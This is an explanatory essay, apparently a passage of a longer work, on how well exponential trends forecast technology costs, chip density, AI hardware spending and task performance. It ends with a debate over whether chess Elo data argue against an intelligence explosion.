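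The actual cost in 2023 was $260 per kilowatt, or $0.26 per watt, in 2020 dollars, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*. It would be a few cents less in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was therefore close and a little too pessimistic. The cost also fell inside the forecast range, but this is weaker evidence because the range included no change from $0.82. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that forecasts of renewable costs made with this method have typically stayed within their 95% ranges. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because Doyne Farmer is an author of both papers and solar power is one of the great successes among the technologies.

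### Wright's law

So far the forecasts have used only the calendar. Wright's law links cost to experience instead: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. If z is cumulative production, the law is

log c = a + ω log z

where a is a constant and ω is usually negative. Each doubling of z multiplies cost by 2^ω. For solar modules ω is about −0.38, so every doubling cuts the cost by 23%.

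Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law with an exponential time trend, which papers in this field call Moore's law for any technology. They hindcast 51 technologies, nearly the same set as before, and the two methods performed almost equally well. When one had a large error, the other usually had a large error in the same direction. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts to compare. The test also favored Wright's law by using actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict, adding further error.

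The methods are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, then log z = log z₀ + rt, and Wright's law becomes

log c = constant + ωrt

This is a straight line in time with slope ωr. For solar modules, ω is −0.38 and r is 0.318, so the slope is −0.121, the same as Lafond and colleagues found when they fitted the time trend separately. The economist Devendra Sahal noticed this identity in 1979.

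Cumulative production fluctuates less than yearly production because each year's output is a small addition to a large total. Lafond and colleagues estimate that when output grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of the cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of yearly output. This smoothing removes much of the variation that would help separate the two laws, so even if Wright's law is true, the data provide little information about ω beyond what the time trend already provides.

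For prediction under business as usual, the choice between Wright's law and a time trend hardly matters, and the time trend is easier to use. The choice matters a great deal to a government considering a subsidy. If production causes costs to fall, doubling production sooner brings the lower cost sooner, whereas under a pure time trend the subsidy pays for more panels without making costs fall faster. The correlation between production and cost doesn't show which is true, because cheaper products also sell more. Wartime is a better test, since governments ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with falling prices. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War indicating that extra demand lowered costs, though Wright's law and an overall exponential trend predicted about equally well even there.

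The two laws' forecasts for solar power may eventually diverge as its growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind capacity kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. The time trend gives a cost for solar electricity of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, with plausible scenarios for slower growth, gives $12 to $15. This difference, less than a factor of two, is small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, so even the actual cost in 2050 might not show which law is more accurate.

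### Other methods and newer tests

Few forecasting studies include a test of this kind. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched the literature from 1990 to 2022 and found 5,498 items. They read 327 in full and kept the 25 that described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against data held back from the fitting. Growth curves were the most common type of method in these studies, accounting for 39% of all method uses. More than half of those were S-curves, which level off towards a ceiling. Machine learning accounted for 26%, though the reviewers count ordinary linear regression as machine learning.

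Tsai and colleagues could not name a best method. Several studies reported that a new model beat the older ones, but usually it was the authors' own model, on a technology of their choice. Some of the comparisons are still informative:

- Zhang and colleagues fitted transistor counts on processors up to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their prediction range.
- In other work, Zhang and colleagues forecast the performance of passenger aeroplanes better by modelling the aeroplane and its engines together than by extending an exponential trend for the aeroplane alone.
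- Sood and colleagues studied 25 technologies in six markets, including batteries, printers and computer memory, and did best with a model in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps.

Expert forecasts have not done well either. In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared expert judgements with projections from the two laws for six energy technologies. According to Tsai and colleagues' summary, the projections were generally closer to actual costs, but both tended to predict too little progress. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three for several decades.

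Baumgärtner and Farmer make a similar comparison with the large models of energy and the economy that climate reports rely on. In the past these models greatly overestimated the future cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that 85% of the recent solar projections they examined were still above their own median forecast. Most of the gap came from out-of-date starting costs, and once they corrected those, the two approaches largely agreed. Starting from the latest price, as the random walk does, avoids this mistake.

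### What the tests cover

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the unit cost of products with long records. Of the 53 technologies in the main hindcast, 39 belong to a category of chemicals that includes metals such as aluminium, and many of those records come from a 1972 book by a consultancy. Only four of the 53 are hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. The records were included because they were available, and people rarely keep decades of cost data on a product that failed. Going by the lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only nine of the series are long enough for even one 20-year forecast, so the method has hardly been tested at the 30- or 40-year horizons that some forecasts need.

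Unit cost is also a favourable measure, because a dollar per kilogram of polyethylene means much the same in any year. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets improved greatly while their prices fell, so the price per set misses part of the progress. Measures other than cost have been tested less. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) found that the working life of spacecraft sent to other bodies in the solar system had doubled every 7 years on average. A time trend and Wright's law fitted the record about equally well, but the paper did not test either as a forecast. Most of the gain came before the 1990s, and for NASA's missions since then the doubling time is 17 years. Over the next 34 years, the first rate would multiply lifespans by 29 and the second by 4.

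An accurate forecast of one component's cost can also leave the cost of the finished product uncertain. In 2023 the module was the smaller part of the investment in a typical solar farm, because mounting, wiring, permits and labour cost between $300 and $900 per kilowatt, depending on the country. These other costs happened to fall by 12% a year, about as fast as module costs, so solar farms became cheap too. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm did not fall at all over almost three decades, possibly because bigger turbines are harder to install. They expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour even if turbines continue on their trend, so a forecast based only on that trend could be too optimistic about wind power.

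## What keeps an exponential trend going and what ends it

The random-walk forecasts assume, without explanation, that average growth will stay the same. Moore did better in 1975 because he asked what was causing the trend. In computing, the causes work at three levels: the chip, the complete computer, and the people and companies who adopt it. Engineers have to fit more components on a chip, designers have to build computers that make full use of those components, and customers have to buy enough computers to pay for the next generation. If one level stalls, the others eventually slow down too.

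### Shrinking the transistor

Components lie side by side on the surface of a chip, so fitting twice as many into the same space requires halving the area of each. A square with half the area has sides √(1/2), or about 0.71, times as long, so manufacturers must print details about 29% smaller for each doubling. Brooks calculates that after 25 doublings the details are 5,793 times smaller, but 33.5 million times as many components fit, because each component shrinks in both length and width.

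Few other products can shrink as digital circuits have. Brooks explains that a digital circuit only has to distinguish yes from no. He compares this to checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table, which works equally well with half as much sand. A milk carton can't shrink this way because it has to hold a given amount of milk. Moore warned in 1965 that components that store energy would not follow his trend either. The sand comparison also implies a limit, because the pile can't be halved once it is down to one grain.

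Smaller transistors brought a second benefit for about thirty years. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without overheating the chip. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

where capacitance is the charge the transistor has to move per volt. Suppose engineers multiply every length and the voltage by 0.71. Capacitance falls to 0.71 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.5, while the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.41. The product is 0.5, so each transistor uses half the power on half the area. The chip has twice as many transistors and runs 41% faster, but each square millimetre gives off the same heat as before. This is Dennard scaling.

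Dennard scaling failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off, and lower voltages make the leak worse. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows the scaling rule, heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. If the frequency is also held fixed, heat per square millimetre still rises by 41%. Leakage was already noticeable in the 1990s, and Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future* dates the breakdown to the mid-2000s. Putting several processors on one chip did not remove the problem, because heat also limits how many of them can run at once.

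### Factories and customers

More accurate printing needs more expensive equipment. The cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Suppose each new factory processes the same number of silicon wafers as the last, and the number of components per wafer doubles every two years. After four years, a new factory costs twice as much but makes four times as many components, so the capital cost per component has halved. If density instead took four years to double, it would rise only as fast as the cost of a factory, and the capital cost per component would stop falling even though the chips were still improving. Moore's original trend, which concerned the cheapest component, can therefore end before the trend in density does.

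Someone also has to buy the output. If chips sell at the same price as before, a factory that costs twice as much needs a market about twice as large. The chip market repeatedly grew enough because cheaper computers had new uses, first in offices, then in homes and phones. Manufacturers of a product with a fixed market would have been unable to fund the next factory long before they reached physical limits.

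Whole computers have at times improved faster than the chips inside them. The fastest machines became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, which is 40 doublings. Growth in components per chip, at one doubling every two years, accounts for 25 of them. The rest came from higher clock speeds, more processors per machine, and better memory, connections and cooling. Some of these other gains came from better engineering, and some from customers paying for bigger machines.

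### A forecast that became a target

Chip makers also began to treat Moore's forecast as a schedule. Brooks describes this for memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled at each step. When 16-kilobit chips were standard, every manufacturer knew roughly when customers would expect 64-kilobit ones, and had to have samples ready by then for engineers designing new computers. Those engineers could plan a couple of years ahead because they knew how much memory would fit on a circuit board, how large the disks would be and how fast the processor would run. A supplier that fell behind risked missing a whole generation of products.

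A shared target can explain why the line was so smooth, but not why companies were able to follow it. A roadmap would not have enabled car makers to double fuel economy every two years, for example. The target also makes the line weaker evidence of a stable underlying process, because the companies were following the same schedule rather than arriving at the same growth rate independently. According to Brooks, they even came to agree on when it should slow down a little.

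Brooks argues that the schedule also discouraged new kinds of computer. The Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, which came out of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, and Japan's fifth-generation project all used different designs and failed, because ordinary processors soon overtook them. The main exception was the graphics processor, or GPU, which was developed for video games, where ordinary processors were not improving fast enough.

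### More researchers for every doubling

The steady line required a growing amount of work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

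"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the research productivity behind Moore's law by dividing the growth rate of transistor counts by the number of researchers. It uses a constant growth rate of 35% a year, the continuous rate that corresponds to a two-year doubling. To estimate the number of researchers, it adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, so it also includes spending on laboratories and materials. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because growth stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before.

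The estimated rise in research spending depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues get a factor of 8 if they weight each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 with a broader definition. Counting only Intel's research gives 347, mostly because Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also note that the rise will look too steep if their records miss some early spending.

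The blog Nintil suspected that Intel, which dominates the spending data, had become bad at research, so it recalculated the trend using only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and suppliers of chip-making equipment. Their spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Nintil concluded that the original finding stands because the 8-fold rise matches the lowest industry-wide estimate. But that estimate covers 43 years and Nintil's covers 20, so Nintil's figures imply that research effort rose about twice as fast. As with Intel, one company's circumstances probably explain some of the difference, since TSMC was still young in 1995.

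A more basic objection, made in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, is that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. The latest doubling added tens of millions of times as many components as the first, so it is not surprising that it took more people. Measured by components added per researcher, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. An essay published by the OECD illustrates the same disagreement about measurement with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year while the amount of research stayed roughly constant. Research productivity therefore held steady in absolute terms, but annual yield growth fell from 1.5% to 1%.

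Both yardsticks are legitimate, but extending a line on a logarithmic scale assumes constant percentage growth, so the percentage yardstick is the relevant one. In Bloom and colleagues' baseline, the required effort doubles about every ten years. At that rate, continuing the old trend for twenty more years would take nearly four times as many researchers as in 2014. That many researchers would be affordable if the chip market kept growing, but much less so if it didn't.

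Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the wider claim that research is becoming less productive. They followed patenting by American companies for 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research has risen. Company growth has weakened even after they account for patents, which suggests that inventions now contribute less to growth, perhaps because good ones fail to reach customers. These findings seriously challenge the claim for the economy as a whole, but less so for chips, because transistor counts measure the technical result directly and do not depend on how well companies turn inventions into growth. Even Asterisk, a magazine that sides with Fort and colleagues, calls Moore's Law perhaps the most compelling evidence that research is becoming less productive.

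### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Growth that depends on customers has an obvious limit. Suppose each owner of a new product persuades other people to buy it at a steady rate. While almost nobody has the product, the number of owners grows by a constant percentage. As the market fills up, there are fewer people left to persuade. If n is the number of owners, L the size of the market and r the early growth rate, then the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − n/L), and

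n(t) = L / (1 + (L/n₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

where n₀ is the number at the start. This is the logistic formula, the simplest S-curve. While n is far below L it is almost identical to the exponential n₀e^(rt), and later it flattens towards L. The same formula can describe a technology that approaches a physical limit.

Two technologies with very different ceilings can look the same for a long time:

| Value reached | Growth rate if the ceiling is 100 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 10,000 |
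|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% of r | 99.99% of r |
| 10 | 90% of r | 99.9% of r |
| 50 | 50% of r | 99.5% of r |
| 90 | 10% of r | 99.1% of r |

At a value of 1, the two growth rates differ by only about 1%, which is far too little to see in noisy real data. In the records that Farmer and Lafond used, the number of transistors per dollar rose by about 0.5 a year on the natural logarithmic scale, with yearly shocks of about 0.24. A 1% drop in growth is 0.005 a year. The average of m years has a standard error of 0.24/√m, so a forecaster would need about 9,000 years of data to detect the drop at two standard errors. Once the value reaches half the ceiling, growth has halved and four years of data are enough. But at an initial growth rate of 0.5 a year, the value takes little more than four years to go from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it, so the slowdown is well under way by the time anyone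 can be confident it has started.

Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, draws the two curves on one chart to make this point, then says that microprocessors are more likely to be on the S-curve. The data alone could not show which curve they are on. Information about the ceiling has to come from somewhere else, such as physics or the size of the market. Even a rough estimate of the ceiling can be quite useful, because a 100-fold error in it shifts the predicted slowdown by only ln(100)/r years, which is about 13 years for a quantity that doubles every two years.

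### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve. Under his law of accelerating returns, as one technology approaches its limits, researchers and investors look harder for a replacement, and they can use the best existing computers to design it. The replacement begins its own S-curve, and although each curve flattens, the line across the top of them keeps rising. He expected computing to continue this way for another century.

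On his chart, computing speed per dollar rose by about fourteen powers of ten in a hundred years, across five kinds of technology. On average, each technology lasted twenty years and raised speed per dollar about 600-fold. If a replacement came ten years late, speed per dollar would end up about 25 times below the trend line.

Chips provide some support for Kurzweil on a smaller scale. When engineers could not shrink the flat transistor any further, they turned its channel on edge, so it stood up from the silicon like a fin. According to Soft Machines, that change in 2012 prolonged the density trend for about a decade. When light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could no longer print fine enough patterns, manufacturers moved to extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres. The machines that use it cost over $100 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies them.

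Travel speed is a useful test because it also had a succession of technologies. Trains overtook horses, aeroplanes overtook trains, and jets overtook propellers. Frase, following the science fiction writer Charles Stross, recalls that around 1950 people expected transport to keep getting faster, and that futurists imagined flying cars and voyages to other planets. Neither cites a forecaster who predicted a particular speed by a particular date, but we can extend the line ourselves. The official airspeed record started at 41 km/h in 1906 and doubled every 11 years on average until 1976, when it stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h. Another fifty years at that rate would have taken it to about 85,000 km/h in 2026, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

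Rockets were in a sense a successor, and brought astronauts back from the Moon at about 40,000 km/h in 1969. But space flight was far too expensive for ordinary travellers, so no growing market paid for the next generation the way computer buyers had paid for the next chip factory. Physics allowed much higher speeds, since light is 300,000 times as fast as the 1976 record. Optimists about computing often point out how much room physics leaves there too. Soft Machines notes that present chips use several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum. That is a good reason to look for a better technology, but it doesn't show that anyone will find an affordable one.

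Frase observes that the great advances after 1950 came in communications rather than travel. This supports the general idea that technology keeps advancing, but it would not have helped anyone who had forecast travel speeds. Kurzweil's argument supports a forecast of computing power only if the next technology improves computing power and arrives on time. The trend in computing has continued through four changes of technology, which is some evidence that it will continue through a fifth, but someone making the same argument about travel in 1960 could have pointed to nearly as many.

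### Computing hardware in 2025 and 2026

Transistor density is now falling behind its old trend. Soft Machines estimates density from the spacing of a chip's wires and gates, because names such as "5 nm" no longer refer to any dimension of the chip. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, but growth has slowed considerably since 2020 and slowed further with TSMC's new "2 nm" process. The industry's 2023 roadmap includes one more large step, a design for 2031 that roughly doubles density by stacking one transistor on top of another. The roadmap shows no further shrinking after that, only more layers. Slower growth in density also makes it harder to lower the cost per transistor, unless factories stop getting more expensive.

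AI chips have kept improving by means other than smaller transistors, which account for only a fraction of the H100's advantage over earlier Nvidia chips. Much of the rest came from shorter number formats and circuits specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Manufacturers also package several pieces of silicon together so that data travel quickly between them. Some of these gains will run out. Going from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones provides three doublings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

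Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so shorter number formats do not inflate its figure of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar. On that measure, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, a 37-fold improvement in performance per dollar. But performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster looking only at the slow period might reasonably have concluded that the trend was over.

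Total computing capacity has grown much faster than value for money. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about six-fold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. As in the table above, it is hard to tell whether this is the start of an S-curve.

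### Better chips and bigger budgets

Computing capacity can grow because a dollar buys more computing or because people spend more dollars. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending, in 2025 dollars, separates the two:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
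| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

The last column shows similar growth in 2024 and 2025, but the causes were quite different. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 85% of the growth in 2024, only 43% in 2025, and about two-thirds over the two years together.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a similar balance over a longer period. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, large systems of AI chips on a single site, and measured how fast the ten leading machines grew from 2019 to early 2025. The number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year, which together raised performance 2.5-fold a year. Because the better chips also cost more, higher spending explains about 70% of this growth, more than the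 half that came from adding chips. The hardware cost of a leading machine rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold. Their data cover perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, so the exact rates are uncertain.

If budgets had stayed constant at that rate of improvement, performance would have doubled every two and a half years instead of every nine months. Power use doubled every year while computing per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, so with a fixed power supply the doubling time would have been about 2.4 years. Under either limit, performance would have grown slightly more slowly than under the two-year Moore's Law, and much more slowly than it has recently.

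Soft Machines calls the growth from buying more chips "fundamentally linear", which is right in the sense that twice as many chips cost about twice as much. But spending has grown exponentially, so for now capacity is growing exponentially too. Such growth is much easier to sustain while spending is small compared with the economy. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of June 2030 would cost $200 billion, contain two million chips and use 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. If the cost kept growing at the same rate, the leading machine of June 2035 would cost about $5 trillion.

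Pilz and colleagues consider the number of chips and the amount of money that their trend implies for 2030 plausible. They expect power to be the main constraint, because the trend implies a need for 9 gigawatts and no existing industrial site uses that much. Companies could get around this by spreading the work over several sites. So far there is no sign of a slowdown at the largest sites. The record holder in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s. By late 2026 the largest known data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, well above the trend. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so for 2027 and 2028 the sites under construction are probably a better guide than any trend line.

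Individual developers can grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Since 2020, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown five-fold a year, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total roughly tripled that year, while OpenAI's supply has grown about four-fold a year. If all three companies grew four-fold a year and the total kept tripling, they would be using all of it within four to six years and could then grow only as fast as the total.

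The two sources of growth also depend on each other. Nvidia and TSMC can pay for new designs and factories because customers keep buying more chips, and the research effort behind each improvement has been rising for decades. If AI companies stopped increasing their budgets, work already under way might sustain the 1.3-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar for a few years, but the gain would probably then slow too.

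## From computing power to performance at a task

To predict how well a machine will play chess or forecast the weather, a forecaster needs both a projection of computing power and an estimate of how performance at the task depends on it. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated this relationship in five fields from historical records. They found that performance rose by about the same amount each time computing power grew tenfold, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing power.

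### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues studied chess programs from one that played on an IBM mainframe in 1957 to those in the 2019 computer championship. They measured computing power by the number of positions a program examined per second and performance by Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the results of their games. For Go, they used programs from 1990 onwards and calculated each one's rating from the rank of its human opponent and the size of the handicap. For weather, they compared the capacity of the computers at NOAA, the American weather agency, with the average error of its temperature forecasts. The error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

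The records for the other two fields, protein structure prediction and oil exploration, are thinner. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. A regular contest called CASP scores predictions of that shape from 0 to 100 by comparing them with laboratory measurements. Of about 200 papers from the contest, only five gave enough detail to estimate the computing power used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but kept only BP. Two had too little data, and they distrusted Chevron's figures, which often jumped between 0 and 100% success from one year to the next. They measured BP's success by the share of its exploratory offshore wells that were not dry.

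In each field they fitted the line

P = a + b log₁₀ C

where P is performance, C is computing power and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in C.

| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained | Gain estimated from successive changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error 0.33 °F lower | 94% | 0.21 |
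| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 |
| BP's drilling success | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing a time trend | 22 |

Now suppose that computing power grows by a fixed percentage, so that C = C₀ × 10^(gt). Substituting this into the line gives

P = a + b log₁₀ C₀ + bgt

which is a straight line in time with slope bg. Exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in performance. In chess, computing power grew by 38% a year, so g is log₁₀ 1.38, or 0.14, and the predicted gain is 242 × 0.14, or about 34 Elo points a year. The observed gain was 37.6. This agreement is not an independent test, because both numbers come from the same history, but it shows how the pieces fit together. It also shows what a slowdown would do. If computing power stopped growing exponentially and rose by the same amount each year, the yearly gain in rating would shrink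 towards zero.

A relation of this shape makes sense in chess because a program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If it considers ten moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. A computer that is ten times faster can look one turn further ahead in the same time, and if each extra turn adds about the same amount to the rating, the rating rises with log C. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

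Computation grows differently in weather models, which divide the atmosphere into blocks. Halving the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation, so resolution improves as the cube root of C, which is a power law and not a logarithm. We can't tell from the records which shape is right for the forecast error. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, and for three-day forecasts the power law explains 92% of the variation, against 94% for the logarithmic line. The two curves nearly coincide over the past, but their predictions differ. The straight line reaches zero error after nine more tenfold increases in C, which is impossible because tiny measurement errors grow day by day. Under the power law, the error falls by 8% with each tenfold increase and never reaches zero.

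BP's figure needs particular care because computing power and time both rose steadily, so the data contain little information about how much each affected drilling success. With computing power held constant, the success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year, because companies drill the easy sites first. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which at 43 points per tenfold increase added about 10 points a year, offsetting most of that decline. Neither trend could last long on its own, because a success rate has to stay between 0 and 100%.

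### How much did computing power cause?

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 49 to 94% of the improvement in these fields, as measured by R². But computing power and programmers' skill rose together over the decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone includes the effects of both. In chess, they assign the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms. Algorithmic progress that rose alongside computing power is already counted in the 242 points, however, so the 12% can include only the progress that did not. They partly acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

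The paper relies on engineers' experiments to argue that computing power causes the improvement. To test whether a computer twice as fast would help, NOAA can let a calculation that has to finish in one hour run for two and check whether the forecast gets better. The paper adds that the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which would make little sense if speed did not help. Both arguments are convincing evidence that more computing power helps, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps, because an experiment at one agency in one year does not measure the slope of a line through fifty years of changing methods.

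A standard check is whether performance rose more in the steps where computing power rose more. This removes the shared upward trend, and the last column of the table gives the results. The Go estimate holds up well. The chess estimate falls to 93 points, with an R² of 3%, and the BP estimate halves. For weather, the effect is statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead and disappears at four to seven days. The protein estimate also holds up, but it comes from only four changes. Thompson and colleagues reasonably object that the check is harsh, because programmers need time to exploit a new machine. The chess check uses 82 changes, although the main fit has only 31 programs, so the two estimates can't cover the same data. Still, the check gives good reason to doubt that a faster computer alone would have added 242 points.

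### Felten's argument from chess

Felten drew a broader lesson from chess ratings in an earlier post for Princeton CITP. His chart of the best programs' ratings since the 1980s shows a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although computing capacity and algorithms both improved exponentially. He used it to answer the statistician I. J. Good, who had written that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Felten argued that if designing machines resembles chess, exponential gains in the designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in what it designs.

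He gives a small model of this. Let I be the intelligence of the machines, and suppose that it grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k log I

Then at a late time T, intelligence I is roughly proportional to T log T. With k = 1, this works because the derivative of T log T, which is log T + 1, nearly equals the logarithm of T log T, which is log T + log log T, for large T. This growth is barely faster than linear. Between T = 10 and T = 100, T log T rises 20-fold, while a straight line through zero rises 10-fold. If the rate of growth were proportional to I itself, again with k = 1, I would grow by a factor of e^90 over the same interval.

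Felten thinks it plausible that machine design is like chess, though he doesn't claim to know this. He bases his view on complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources, and he puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. This is a good reply to the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, since he only has to describe a possible world in which it doesn't. But the chess chart is weaker evidence that we live in that world than it seems, because whether progress in chess is linear depends on the unit used to measure it.

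### The same games in other units

According to the standard formula, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) sets out, a player with rating R₁ should score against a player with rating R₂ an average of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A little rearranging gives

E / (1 − E) = 10^((R₁ − R₂)/400)

The left side is the odds, the points a player wins for each point lost, so the Elo rating is already a logarithm. A lead of 100 rating points means odds of 1.8 to 1, or 64% of the points played for, and a lead of 242 means odds of 4 to 1.

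Suppose we define a player's strength as s = 10^(R/400), so that the odds between two players are simply the ratio of their strengths. Putting R = a + 242 log₁₀ C into this definition gives

s = constant × C^(242/400)

or roughly C^0.6. This is a power law, and it makes exactly the same predictions about every game as the straight line in Elo. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, note that any logarithmic relation between Elo and computing power can be rewritten this way. The exponent differs between games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex, a simpler board game, and found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the games. Those are odds of 2 to 1, so in Hex strength is roughly proportional to computing power.

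By this measure, chess programs improved exponentially. A gain of 37.6 Elo points a year multiplies strength by 1.24 and doubles it every 3.2 years, while computing power doubled every 2.2. A third unit gives yet another shape:

| Computing power | Elo lead over the original program | Odds against it | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
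| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

The second, third and fourth columns all describe the same programs. If computing power grows exponentially, the second column plotted over time is a straight line, the third is an exponential, and the fourth is the flattening half of an S-curve.

Readers raised this objection at once, and Felten answered it in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that exponentiating the ratings gives an equivalent system, which he called ExpElo, and that the same step can make any linear measure exponential. He wrote that the question is which measure best matches what people mean by intelligence at the task. He chose Elo for chess because chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. One commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that games only rank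 players, so the growth rate of any number assigned to the players is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of pictures an image recognition system gets wrong.

Felten's appeal to custom is reasonable for describing players, because equal steps in Elo correspond to equal changes in the odds, which is what a tournament organiser needs. It is much less help for his growth model, where the right unit is whichever one governs the speed of further progress, a question that chess custom doesn't address. If the rate of progress follows a power law like the one for strength in chess, dI/dt = kI^0.6, then intelligence grows in the long run as T^2.5, and increases about 300-fold between T = 10 and T = 100 instead of 20-fold. With the exponent of 1 from Hex, growth is exponential. With an exponent above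 1, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. The same kind of evidence from games can therefore support slow growth or an explosion, depending on the unit chosen, and results from games don't show which unit is right.

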